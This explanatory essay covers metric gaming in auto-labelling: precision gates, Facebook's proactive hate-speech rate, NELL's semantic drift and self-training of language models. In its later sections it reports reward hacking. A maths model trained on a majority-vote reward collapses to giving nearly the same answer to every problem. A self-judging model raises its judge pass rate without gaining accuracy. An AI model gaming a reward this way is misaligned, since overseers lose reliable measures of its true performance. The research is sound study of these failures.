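A fall in recall isn't enough to show gaming, because a cautious company might want the gate that promotes only 200 labels. Under the definition of reward hacking, a change counts as gaming if it raises the reported figure but leaves the people who rely on the labels no better off, judged by how serious they considered each kind of error before seeing the result.

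Tightening the gate cuts the number of promoted labels from 1,000 to 200, which removes 48 wrong labels but also 752 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong label does more than 752 ÷ 48, or about 15.7, times as much harm as a correct one does good. Suppose each correct automatic refund saves £2 of a clerk's time. If each wrong refund costs £40, the looser gate loses £100 and the stricter one gains £316, so the company should tighten it. If each wrong refund costs £20, the looser gate gains £900 and the stricter one only £356. In that second case, a team that tightened the gate and reported 99% precision as an improvement would be gaming the metric, even if it meant well.

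A team has to decide how much harm each kind of error does before it chooses a threshold, because a team that decides afterwards can justify almost any threshold. It should also count harm to people outside the team, such as customers who wait longer for a refund. A company that advertises "99% precision, one request in ten found" isn't misleading anybody, but it may still have chosen a bad tradeoff between precision and recall.

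Near-copies always fail this test, because nobody benefits from them. Proposing fewer labels fails if nobody uses the unpromoted ones, because then only the figure changes. Withdrawing known errors passes, but presenting the resulting 97.9% as the gate's accuracy does not. A looser definition can pass if the people using the labels wanted questions about refunds all along.

### Setting the gate from validation labels

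In threshold-based auto-labelling, the method that Vishwakarma and colleagues analysed, the program picks the lowest confidence threshold at which

estimated error + C × standard deviation of the estimate ≤ tolerated error.

The estimate comes from the human-labelled validation items above the threshold, and the constant C sets the size of the safety margin.

With too few validation labels, a bad threshold can pass by chance. Suppose the tolerated error is 5%, there is no safety margin, and 10% of the labels above some threshold are wrong. If only 20 validation emails score above it, the threshold passes when at most one of them is wrong, which has a 39% chance of happening. With 200 such emails, the chance of passing falls below 1%. The program also tries many thresholds and takes the lowest that passes, which makes it more likely that a bad one is chosen. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove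 more generally that if the validation set is too small, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true error exceeds the estimate by more than a given amount.

In one experiment on artificial data, the tolerated error was 1%. With 100 validation labels and no safety margin, the average error was 3.1%. With 2,000 labels it was 1.3%, and adding a margin lowered it to 0.5%.

Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, was harder. With a tolerated error of 10% and no safety margin, the error was 13.4% even with 10,000 validation labels. The program set a separate threshold for each class, and 10,000 labels provide only about 50 per class. Adding a safety margin reduced the error to 9%, but the share of images that the program labelled fell from 43.8% to 32.2%. With only 2,000 validation labels, the program labelled nothing, and the results list its error as 0%.

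More validation labels won't make up for a confidence score that barely separates right labels from wrong ones. *Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with a tolerated error of 5%. Using the model's ordinary confidence scores, the program labelled 2.9% of the images and got 10% of those wrong, so a gate that promotes very little isn't necessarily precise. A common correction for overconfidence raised the share labelled to 4.9%, but also raised the error to 14%. The paper then used half of the validation data to train a small network that produced better confidence scores, and the other half to set the threshold. This version labelled about 50% of the images with an error of 3.4%.

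*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provably keeps the expected share of errors among accepted labels within a set limit. The method starts from a small set of items with reference labels and picks out those that the labeller got wrong. For each new label, it counts how many of these known mistakes the labeller was more certain about. If there were hardly any, the new label is probably correct. The method then accepts as many labels as it can within the limit. On difficult maths problems with a 5% limit, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed the limit, and it assumes that the new items come from the same source as the reference set.

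Huang and colleagues point out that accepting very few labels is a trivial way to get a low error rate. They therefore also report "power", the share of the labeller's correct labels that the method accepts. If we count only positive labels, the gate in the refund example has a power of 950 ÷ 1,750, or 54%. But power doesn't count requests the labeller missed. If the labeller proposed only its 1,000 safest labels and the gate promoted them all, power would rise to 100% while recall fell to 47.5%.

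### Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech

Facebook's proactive rate shows how misleading a self-chosen denominator can be. Meta, Facebook's parent company, calculates it by dividing the amount of content it found and acted on before users reported it by all the content it acted on. The system's own decisions set the denominator, as they do for promoted precision, but the proactive rate isn't a form of precision because it doesn't measure whether those decisions were right.

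*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) reports that the rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% at the end of 2017 to about 95% three years later. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports a rate of over 97% by October 2021. Kantor and Rosen both worked at the company.

Internal estimates of how much hate speech the company removed were far lower. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* includes the opening of a Wall Street Journal report on leaked documents. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules. In March 2021, another team estimated 3% to 5%. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes an internal document with "an optimistic estimate" that the company deleted less than 5% of all hate speech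 posted. CNN (2021) also reported a figure of 3% to 5%. The Journal's figures are shares of views, while CBS News and CNN describe shares of hate speech, so the estimates aren't strictly comparable.

A proactive rate of 97% is compatible with any of them. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 50, of which its software found 48 before anyone complained. The proactive rate is 96%, and 950 posts stay up. The rate can also rise because the company removes fewer posts. If the company had previously removed 12 posts after complaints instead of 2, its rate would have been 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, so leaving ten more hateful posts up would have raised the rate by 16 points. According to the Journal's report, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which inflated the apparent success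 of its AI.

Changes in counting rules also affected the rate. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that in 2020 the company stopped classing "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and revised its past figures. In 2023 it stopped treating comments as reported when users had reported only the post above them, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation. Under a stricter rule that took effect in late 2022, the company no longer counted content as proactively found if a user reported it before the company acted. The company published these changes, so they aren't evidence of concealment, but they make the rate harder to compare over time.

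Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should look at prevalence instead. Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views of content and having reviewers label that content. The prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.05% in the second quarter of 2021, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021). He also defended the high threshold for automatic removal, because a lower one would delete more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. When its confidence was lower, the software could show a post to fewer people instead.

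Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because the sample can include hate speech that the software missed. But it doesn't refute the internal estimates, because it is a share of all views, while they are shares of hate speech. An audit of the calculations wouldn't resolve this. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an auditor's opinion that supports the company's claim that it prepared its figures according to specified criteria. A proactive rate can be correct under those criteria and still give the public little information about what stays up.

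Prevalence also depends on how reviewers apply the definition. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in several categories largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

In 2025 Meta openly made its gate stricter, raising the confidence its systems needed before removing content and sometimes requiring several layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that this halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while removals and proactive rates fell across a range of policy areas. Prevalence stayed largely the same, though violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% of views. Social Media Today objected that removing far less content will produce fewer mistakes anyway. It does reduce the number of mistakes, but it needn't raise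 precision, which depends on the share of removals that are wrong.

Meta now publishes that share as well. It estimated precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026. In December 2024, before the change, the company estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Precision may have improved, but the estimates may not cover the same kinds of removals.

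Meta announced the trade-off and published figures that got worse, which counts against a charge of gaming. But the people who benefit from fewer wrongful removals aren't always the people harmed by the remaining posts, and Meta decided how to weigh their interests. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Some posts that once counted as violations therefore no longer do. Even together, precision and prevalence don't measure what share of violating posts Meta removes, because precision is a share of removals and prevalence is a share of views.

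## When promoted labels train the next round of labels

In the refund example, the company used promoted labels only for counts, reports and payments to customers. Many systems also use them to train the next version of the labeller, which can then learn from a wrong label and produce more like it. The resulting drop in precision is easy to confuse with reward hacking, but it can happen even when nobody is trying to raise precision.

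### Bootstrapping, semantic drift and confirmation bias

Bootstrapping is a method in which a program starts from a few examples, labels more items itself, and learns from its own labels. Suppose the task is to collect names of cities from web pages:

1. People supply seed examples, such as Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino.
2. The program finds phrases that often surround the seeds and learns patterns from them, such as "mayor of X" and "live in X".
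3. It applies the patterns to more text, which yields new candidates.
4. A gate promotes the best-supported candidates to the list of cities.
5. The program retrains on the longer list, learns more patterns, and repeats the cycle.

*Never Ending Learning*, a set of slides by Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), gives an example in which the process goes wrong almost at once. The program's patterns find San Francisco and Austin, but also "denial", because people write about living in denial. Once "denial" is on the list of cities, the program learns the pattern "traits such as X", which adds "anxiety" and "selfishness".

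Researchers call this semantic drift, which McIntosh (2010) defines in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping* as a shift of a list's intended meaning into another category during bootstrapping. Her example is a list of women's names that drifts into gemstones after the program adds Ruby and Pearl. Both are women's names, so drift can begin with correct but ambiguous labels, and auditing the list at that stage would reveal no errors.

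Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling is a model's tendency to grow more confident in its own mistakes because it trains on them. With the usual loss function for a yes-or-no classifier, training moves the model's raw score for an item in proportion to

label − confidence.

Suppose the labeller gives a complaint about a late parcel a 0.92 chance of being a refund request, and the gate promotes that label. The pseudo-label is 1, so the difference between label and prediction is +0.08, and training pushes the confidence higher, just as it would for a real refund request. A clerk's reference label of 0 would make the difference −0.92 and push the confidence down hard. Semantic drift is a change in what a category contains, while confirmation bias is a change in how sure the model is, and one can contribute to the other. Neither could arise in the auto-labelling method that Vishwakarma and colleagues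 analysed, because its machine labels never entered the training set.

### NELL's two tiers and its promotion rule

The best-documented case is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and meant it to run forever. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a run of 67 days. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each category and relation had 10 to 15 seed examples.

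Four components of NELL proposed facts. One learned text patterns from 2 billion sentences, and another extracted facts from lists and tables on web pages. A third classified phrases by their form, such as their last word. The fourth inferred new relations using rules, such as the rule that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. After every ten rounds, people spent a few minutes approving or rejecting these rules, but they did not otherwise intervene.

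NELL kept its facts in two tiers, candidate facts and beliefs. Its gate promoted a candidate to a belief if one component gave it a confidence above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower confidence. The gate rejected a candidate that already belonged to an incompatible category, and it checked that relations linked the right kinds of things. Every component then retrained on the beliefs, which NELL never demoted.

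For the text and web-page components, the confidence came from a simple formula:

confidence = 1 − 0.5^c,

where c is the number of learned patterns or page templates that had extracted the candidate. Three patterns give 0.875, and four give 0.9375, which is enough for promotion without a second component. The formula in effect treats each pattern as an independent witness with an even chance of being wrong. Patterns learned from the same mistaken belief are not independent. The requirement of four also stays the same however many patterns a category has, and Mitchell and colleagues report that "emotions" had 490 after 100 rounds.

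### How precision fell over 67 days

NELL completed 66 rounds and promoted 242,453 beliefs. To see how precision changed, the researchers divided the run into three periods and had people judge 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Precision of new beliefs | Precision of all beliefs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 90% |
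| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 81% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 74% |

With samples of 100, each estimate could be several points off, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 90% to 57%. The paper's abstract gives the pooled figure of 74%, which correctly estimates the share of all NELL's beliefs that were true. A user deciding whether to trust the latest promotions would need the 57% figure instead, because by the end about 33,000 of NELL's 76,000 new beliefs were wrong.

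A different program shows a similar decline. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, used bootstrapping to collect biomedical terms in ten categories, such as diseases and drugs. Precision was 90.3% for the first 200 terms in each category, 82.3% for terms 401 to 600, and 62.0% for terms 801 to 1,000. Over all 1,000 it was 78.6%. Precision also varied with the seeds, ranging from 79% to 94% over the first 100 terms when the same program started from ten different random sets of correct seeds.

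NELL's decline was very uneven across categories. Carlson and colleagues picked seven categories at random and judged samples of up to 25 beliefs from each period. In the last period, six of the seven were still between 80% and 100% correct. In the seventh, cardGame, precision fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, while the number of promotions went from 584 to 552 to 2,472. Web pages about casinos are full of spam, and NELL promoted strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games.

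If we weight the seven categories by their promotions, their combined precision falls from 92% to 81% to 58%, much like NELL's as a whole. Without cardGame, it goes from 95% to 86% and back up to 94%. In this sample, most of the final drop came from that one bad category, which was adding promotions faster than the good ones. Its share of the seven categories' promotions rose from 6% in the first period to 38% in the last. Seven categories are too few to show that the same thing happened across all 123, and the close match with the overall figures may be luck. But the slides by Mitchell and colleagues also describe problems in a minority of categories and relations. After 100 rounds, 45 of 182 needed major correction, while the rest had an estimated precision of 90% or more.

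### How "persistent cookies" became a baked good

NELL had correctly labeled cookies as baked goods. From that label, its text component learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which web pages use about browser cookies. The pattern then picked out "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer, as a candidate baked good. A second component, which classified phrases by their form, had learned from existing labels that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability. The gate promoted the candidate because two components supported it.

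The rule that accepted several weaker sources relied on the components making different mistakes. More than half of all promotions rested on more than one source. If two components are each wrong about 20% of candidates, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same candidate only 4% of the time. If the second makes the same mistake whenever the first does, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and the second component's agreement adds no evidence. Here both components had learned from the same word. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge some correlation between these two components' errors, but they think the results generally support combining components.

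Tom Mitchell, who led the project, told a similar story to the New York Times, which the blog Moral Machines (2010) quotes. NELL had classed "Internet cookies" as a baked good and had processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it processed "I deleted my files", it classed files as probable baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes", and *NELL*, a Carnegie Mellon news page, calls it a "domino effect". Because NELL never demoted a belief, such a mistake would have remained in the training data for every later round unless a person removed it.

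### Harder items or accumulated errors

Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed more accurate extraction to keep precision from falling. NELL also made mistakes that led it to learn further mistakes. The paper doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

The "emotions" category probably shows both. NELL's earliest entries were words like "shame", "guilt" and "regret". After 100 rounds it had 2,636 entries, and the latest included "policy_relevance" and "fearand". There aren't 2,636 common words for emotions, so NELL was bound to run short of easy ones. But its latest patterns also included "browser with JavaScript _", which it probably didn't learn from words like "shame".

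The team could separate the two explanations by saving NELL as it stood after rounds 22, 44 and 66, running each version on the same unseen web pages, and having people judge the results. Each version would have to propose the same number of beliefs, since one that proposes fewer can look more precise. If the later versions did worse on the same pages, harder items couldn't be the reason. If they did equally well or better, accumulated errors would be an unlikely cause of the decline. The paper defined success in a similar way: NELL should be able to return to yesterday's text and extract more from it, more accurately. However, the published precision figures compare different beliefs in each period.

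A more direct experiment would copy NELL after round 22, correct the wrong beliefs in one copy, and let both continue. Any later difference in precision would come from the early errors. Doing this for every category would mean checking 88,502 beliefs, but a few categories would be enough to start with. The corrected copy would still contain correct but ambiguous entries such as "cookies", so the experiment would miss drift that began with such entries.

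Another, easier option would start with the 100 beliefs sampled from the last period, about 43 of which were wrong. If NELL's records of its sources were complete enough, the researchers could trace each wrong belief back through the patterns that produced it and count how many depended on an earlier mistake.

### Was this reward hacking?

NELL's decline was not reward hacking, because no component was rewarded for precision. People estimated precision after the run had finished, so the estimates could not have affected it. The components adapted to the current list of beliefs, while the promotion rule stayed fixed. Measured precision also fell, whereas a system hacking that measure would have kept it high while the labels got worse.

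The support that a candidate needed to pass the gate was the closest thing NELL had to a score. Retraining could increase the support for wrong candidates, as it did for "persistent cookies", so passing the gate became weaker evidence that a belief was true. This resembles causal Goodhart, because NELL's own promotions changed the relationship between support and truth. But nothing in NELL selected for behaviour that would increase support. Its errors depended on which ambiguous words and spam it encountered.

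This distinction affects the choice of remedy. NELL had no precision target to drop, but keeping wrong beliefs out of its training data would have helped. When a system optimises a score, removing known errors may not be enough, because training or selection will favour the errors the check still misses.

Both problems can occur in one system. If a team builds ten versions of NELL and keeps the one whose components agree most often, it is using agreement as a score, and it may keep the version whose components share the most mistakes. The same risk arises in reinforcement learning when a model earns a reward for agreeing with its own answers.

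### Information from outside the loop

The methods that reduced drift mostly gave the program information that its own labels didn't contain. For example, NELL's designers specified which categories exclude each other, such as athletes and sports. In an earlier ten-round test that Mitchell and colleagues cite, the text component alone reached 41% precision on categories, the web-page component alone reached 59%, and the two together, with constraints of this kind, reached 90%. Such constraints help only with the conflicts they cover, and NELL apparently had no constraint that ruled out "Internet cookies" as a baked good.

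McIntosh tested a similar idea on biomedical terms. Experts added "negative" categories, such as animals and amino acids, not to collect their terms but to draw away terms that would otherwise end up on the wrong list. Precision over the first 1,000 terms rose from 68.6% to 82.8% with one expert's categories and to 77.8% with another's. In related work, an expert spent about 15 days designing and adjusting such categories.

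McIntosh and Curran found that a program can also make better use of the information it already has. Their filter calculates, for each new term,

drift = average similarity to the first terms on the list ÷ average similarity to the latest terms.

Similarity here means appearing in similar contexts. A low ratio suggests the term belongs with recent additions that have already drifted, so the program rejects it. The filter improved precision by over 10% on long lists. It relies on the earliest terms being good, which is reasonable when they are close to seeds that people chose. If the list was wrong from the start, the filter would preserve its errors.

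From round 100, the NELL team spent about five minutes reviewing each category or relation every ten rounds. When one had gone badly wrong, a quick remedy was to delete everything NELL had extracted after a certain round and label some negative examples. According to what appears to be the team's own account, quoted on the website History of Information, estimated precision was 71% before these reviews began in June 2010 and about 87% in a spot test in July. Some of that rise may have come from deleting wrong beliefs. The precision of beliefs promoted after the reviews would be a better measure of whether NELL had improved.

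### Language models trained on their own text

A language model can also train on its own output. In naive self-training, the model writes text, trains on it with little or no selection, and repeats. Some earlier studies reported that models improved this way, and others reported "model collapse", in which models get worse with each round. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that the studies that found improvement typically used strong models and carefully designed ways of producing or selecting text, while those that found collapse usually used small models and plain generation.

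They therefore tried plain generation on more capable models, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens (words or parts of words) and then trained on them. It started each passage from nothing, or from 3 or 64 tokens of real text. By the end, the smaller model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6.

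The researchers also tested filters that work somewhat like a gate. The smaller model wrote three times as much text, and they kept only the third that it found most predictable, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter. The first two filters avoided most or all of the loss, but none raised the score above the original 59.9.

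To check whether the training settings were at fault, the researchers trained both models on a billion tokens from an existing corpus instead. The smaller model rose to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, so the self-written text seems to be the problem. A separate language model, GPT-4o, also preferred the original training text in most comparisons, and by a wider margin after each round. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4o's preferences are only a proxy for how useful a text is for training.

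"Collapse" is a strong word for a loss of about one or two points over three rounds. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, mostly got worse, but in one setting the larger model's perplexity improved after the first round, and the paper gives different starting perplexities in different tables. The researchers caution that much larger models might behave differently. The comparison with NELL is loose because ordinary text doesn't come with labels that are simply right or wrong.

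Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training probably works because people design pipelines that "inject external intelligence", such as crafted prompts, task-specific sampling and quality filters. This fits the evidence from NELL and the biomedical lists, but the experiments showed only that the plain method fails. They included none of these elements except a perplexity filter, which used the model's own predictions. A stronger test would add one element at a time to the same model and measure the gain from each. Like the perplexity filter, a second pass by the same labeller can remove some bad labels but adds no new facts about the emails. A labelling team can get those facts from a clerk who reads a sample of the emails.

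## When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

NELL's components could agree on a wrong fact, but NELL's training didn't reward agreement the way a majority-vote reward does. Because a majority-vote reward comes from the model's own answers, training can continue on problems that have no reference labels. Accuracy often rises at first, sometimes almost as fast as with correct labels, but in longer runs it often falls again while agreement keeps rising.

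### How a vote becomes a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, apply the method to maths problems. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. The program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one, which becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Every response that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
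4. The program adjusts the model to make the rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose the model answers one problem correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 15% of the time. The vote picks that particular wrong answer, and an update doubles its weight. The weights are now 90, 40 and 15, so agreement rises to 90 ÷ 145, or 62%, and accuracy falls to 28%. A second update raises agreement to 77% and lowers accuracy to 17%. If the correct answer had started at 45% and the particular wrong one at 40%, the same two updates would have raised accuracy to 77%.

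| Updates | Agreement | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Accuracy if the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 62% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% | 77% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 96% |

Agreement is the same in both cases, so nobody can use the votes to tell them apart. A gate that promotes answers with at least 75% agreement would reject the wrong answer before training and accept it after two updates.

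The damage is also hard to undo. After five updates, a sample of 32 answers has about a 42% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case even a perfect label would have nothing to reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating wrong pseudo-labels as a fixed problem, when the problem gets worse during training.

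He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the general rule. If the majority answer has a share p, a complete update changes it to

p × w ÷ (p × w + 1 − p), where w = e^(1/β).

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. The example above uses w = 2. A real training step moves only part of the way. The paper proves that if the majority answer never changes and its share keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

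Under this rule, average accuracy can rise while some problems get worse. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer 45% of the time on 70 of 100 problems, where it is the most common answer, and 40% of the time on the other 30, where a wrong answer is more common. Two updates raise average accuracy from 43.5% to about 59%, and further updates would bring it close to 70%, the share of problems where the majority answer is correct. The rule therefore predicts that accuracy levels off. Accuracy could collapse only if the majority answers changed, and the theorem assumes that they don't.

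Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by sampling luck from errors that arise because the model's most probable answer is wrong. A larger sample reduces the first kind of error but doesn't correct the second. In the example, luck helps, because the correct answer would win the vote by chance about 34% of the time with 32 samples but only about 4% of the time with 1,000. Wang and colleagues add that a team generally can't tell that the most probable answer is wrong without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a correct one.

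### Runs that improved and then collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on three sets of problems. At each step, the model generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems. They tested it on three separate sets of competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and on two of the training sets it roughly matched a model trained with correct answers.

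The third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, most of them from a competition training website. Accuracy on the test problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving. The agreement reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This strategy is ideal under the agreement reward, because a model that answers "7" to everything always agrees with itself. The model gamed the reward rather than tampering with it, since the program counted the votes correctly throughout.

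He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller general model, on about 17,000 DAPO problems and varied the sampling randomness, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

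They also compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. One of these, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread over its vocabulary, averaged over the response. It uses no vote and doesn't score the final answer separately. Two others rewarded low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, and the model learned to repeat itself. The fourth multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, which favours short responses, and the model's answers became too brief. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined most slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the training data.

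Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got a worse result for self-certainty in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where it collapsed in every setting they tried. They used 1,024 training problems and compared Qwen and Llama models. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for a maths-specialised Qwen model, on maths and science problems. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. The two papers used different models and training lengths, so they don't settle which of these rewards is safer.

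Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. This makes the method more attractive for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of questions than for general training.

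### Agreement compared with accuracy

Rising agreement is only weak evidence that a model is hacking its reward, or that it is improving. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with correct labels and once with majority votes. In the run with correct labels, the average share of answers that matched the majority rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, even though that run never rewarded agreement. The share of problems where the majority was correct only went from 34% to 37%, and it moved up and down in between.

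The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy is more informative. It grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the majority-vote run but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the other. Measuring it requires reference labels for at least some of the problems.

Wrong majorities are also more common on harder problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they increase sharply with difficulty on several benchmarks. In Wilson and colleagues' results for MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, the majority of 64 answers before training was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems (49%). On the rest, the figure works out at about 16%. A team that uses votes because its problems are too hard to label will therefore often get wrong labels.

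### The case that wrong votes do little harm

Wilson and colleagues accept that many votes are wrong but argue that the errors largely cancel out. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, and training adds up the changes computed from all the problems in a batch and applies the total. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. In the first batch of the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

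If this is right, wrong labels do serious harm only when they push the model in a common direction. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times one push, but in unrelated directions they add up to only about ten times one push, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. Correct labels share a direction because they all favour sound reasoning, so in a large enough batch their combined effect outgrows that of the unrelated errors, however common those errors are.

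The next premise is that majority-vote errors are unrelated to each other. The paper measures this with the cosine between two pushes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between errors on different problems was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. For correct labels it was 0.007 to 0.022. After a correction for sampling noise, the majority-vote and correct-label updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on all five models tested.

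A further test supports the claim that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. The researchers flipped about 20% of the correct rewards at random, and the update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule, targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the update and the right direction fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the right direction.

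Majority-vote training also corrected some wrong majority answers. After 20 steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 hard problems where it was initially wrong, and was no longer correct on 3 of the 68 where it was initially right. Nearly all of these problems were absent from the training data, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

These measurements are good evidence that a wrong label is much less harmful than the two-update example suggests. However, the main comparison covers only problems on which some sampled answers are right and others wrong. If every answer is wrong, correct labels cause no change because there is nothing to reinforce, but a majority vote can still reinforce the most common wrong answer. With such problems included, the expected update for Qwen3-4B-Base still pointed in about the right direction, but the part of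 the update that pointed elsewhere grew from 43% to 75% of the size of the correct-label update.

Correct labels still produced a better model than majority-vote labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct labels. Doubling the batch size in the majority-vote run didn't close the gap at step 10, so random error in each batch probably isn't the cause.

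### Where this conflicts with the collapse results

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues also found that training on some problems changes the answers to others. They trained a model separately on six problems for which its highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two unrelated problems. In another experiment, they trained the model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. It became more consistent in its wrong answers to these problems but more accurate on two sets of competition problems. An account in which training on a problem affects only the answers to that problem can't explain either result.

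The runs also differ in length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 problems each, or 6,656 in total. The DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed, but it suggests that Wilson and colleagues' run may have stopped about where a decline would begin. They report that their majority-vote model's output became sharply more random after step 15, but don't analyse that stage. They also found that errors accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would.

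A model that gives every problem the same answer has the kind of shared error that they warn about. The errors could be unrelated early in training and become shared later. An experiment by Rahman and colleagues fits this explanation. Before training began, they replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, although Llama models got worse from about 50%. Those labels stayed fixed, whereas under a majority-vote reward the model can raise its reward by changing the labels.

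He et al. argue that the outcome depends on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness, and that a large enough training run will eventually collapse. Wilson et al. argue that it depends instead on whether errors share a direction, and they recommend fresh, varied problems to prevent this. Continuing Wilson et al.'s runs for 1,000 steps, while measuring whether the errors share a direction, could test their criterion. If the errors line up before accuracy falls, the criterion is right, but the training may itself create the conditions in which it fails. If accuracy falls while the errors stay unrelated, the criterion is incomplete.

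### Self-play against the model's own verdicts

A model can also judge its own answers one at a time. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3-4B generated answers, judged them without a reference answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a comparison run that rewarded matching the correct answer instead, the pass rate wasn't inflated and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

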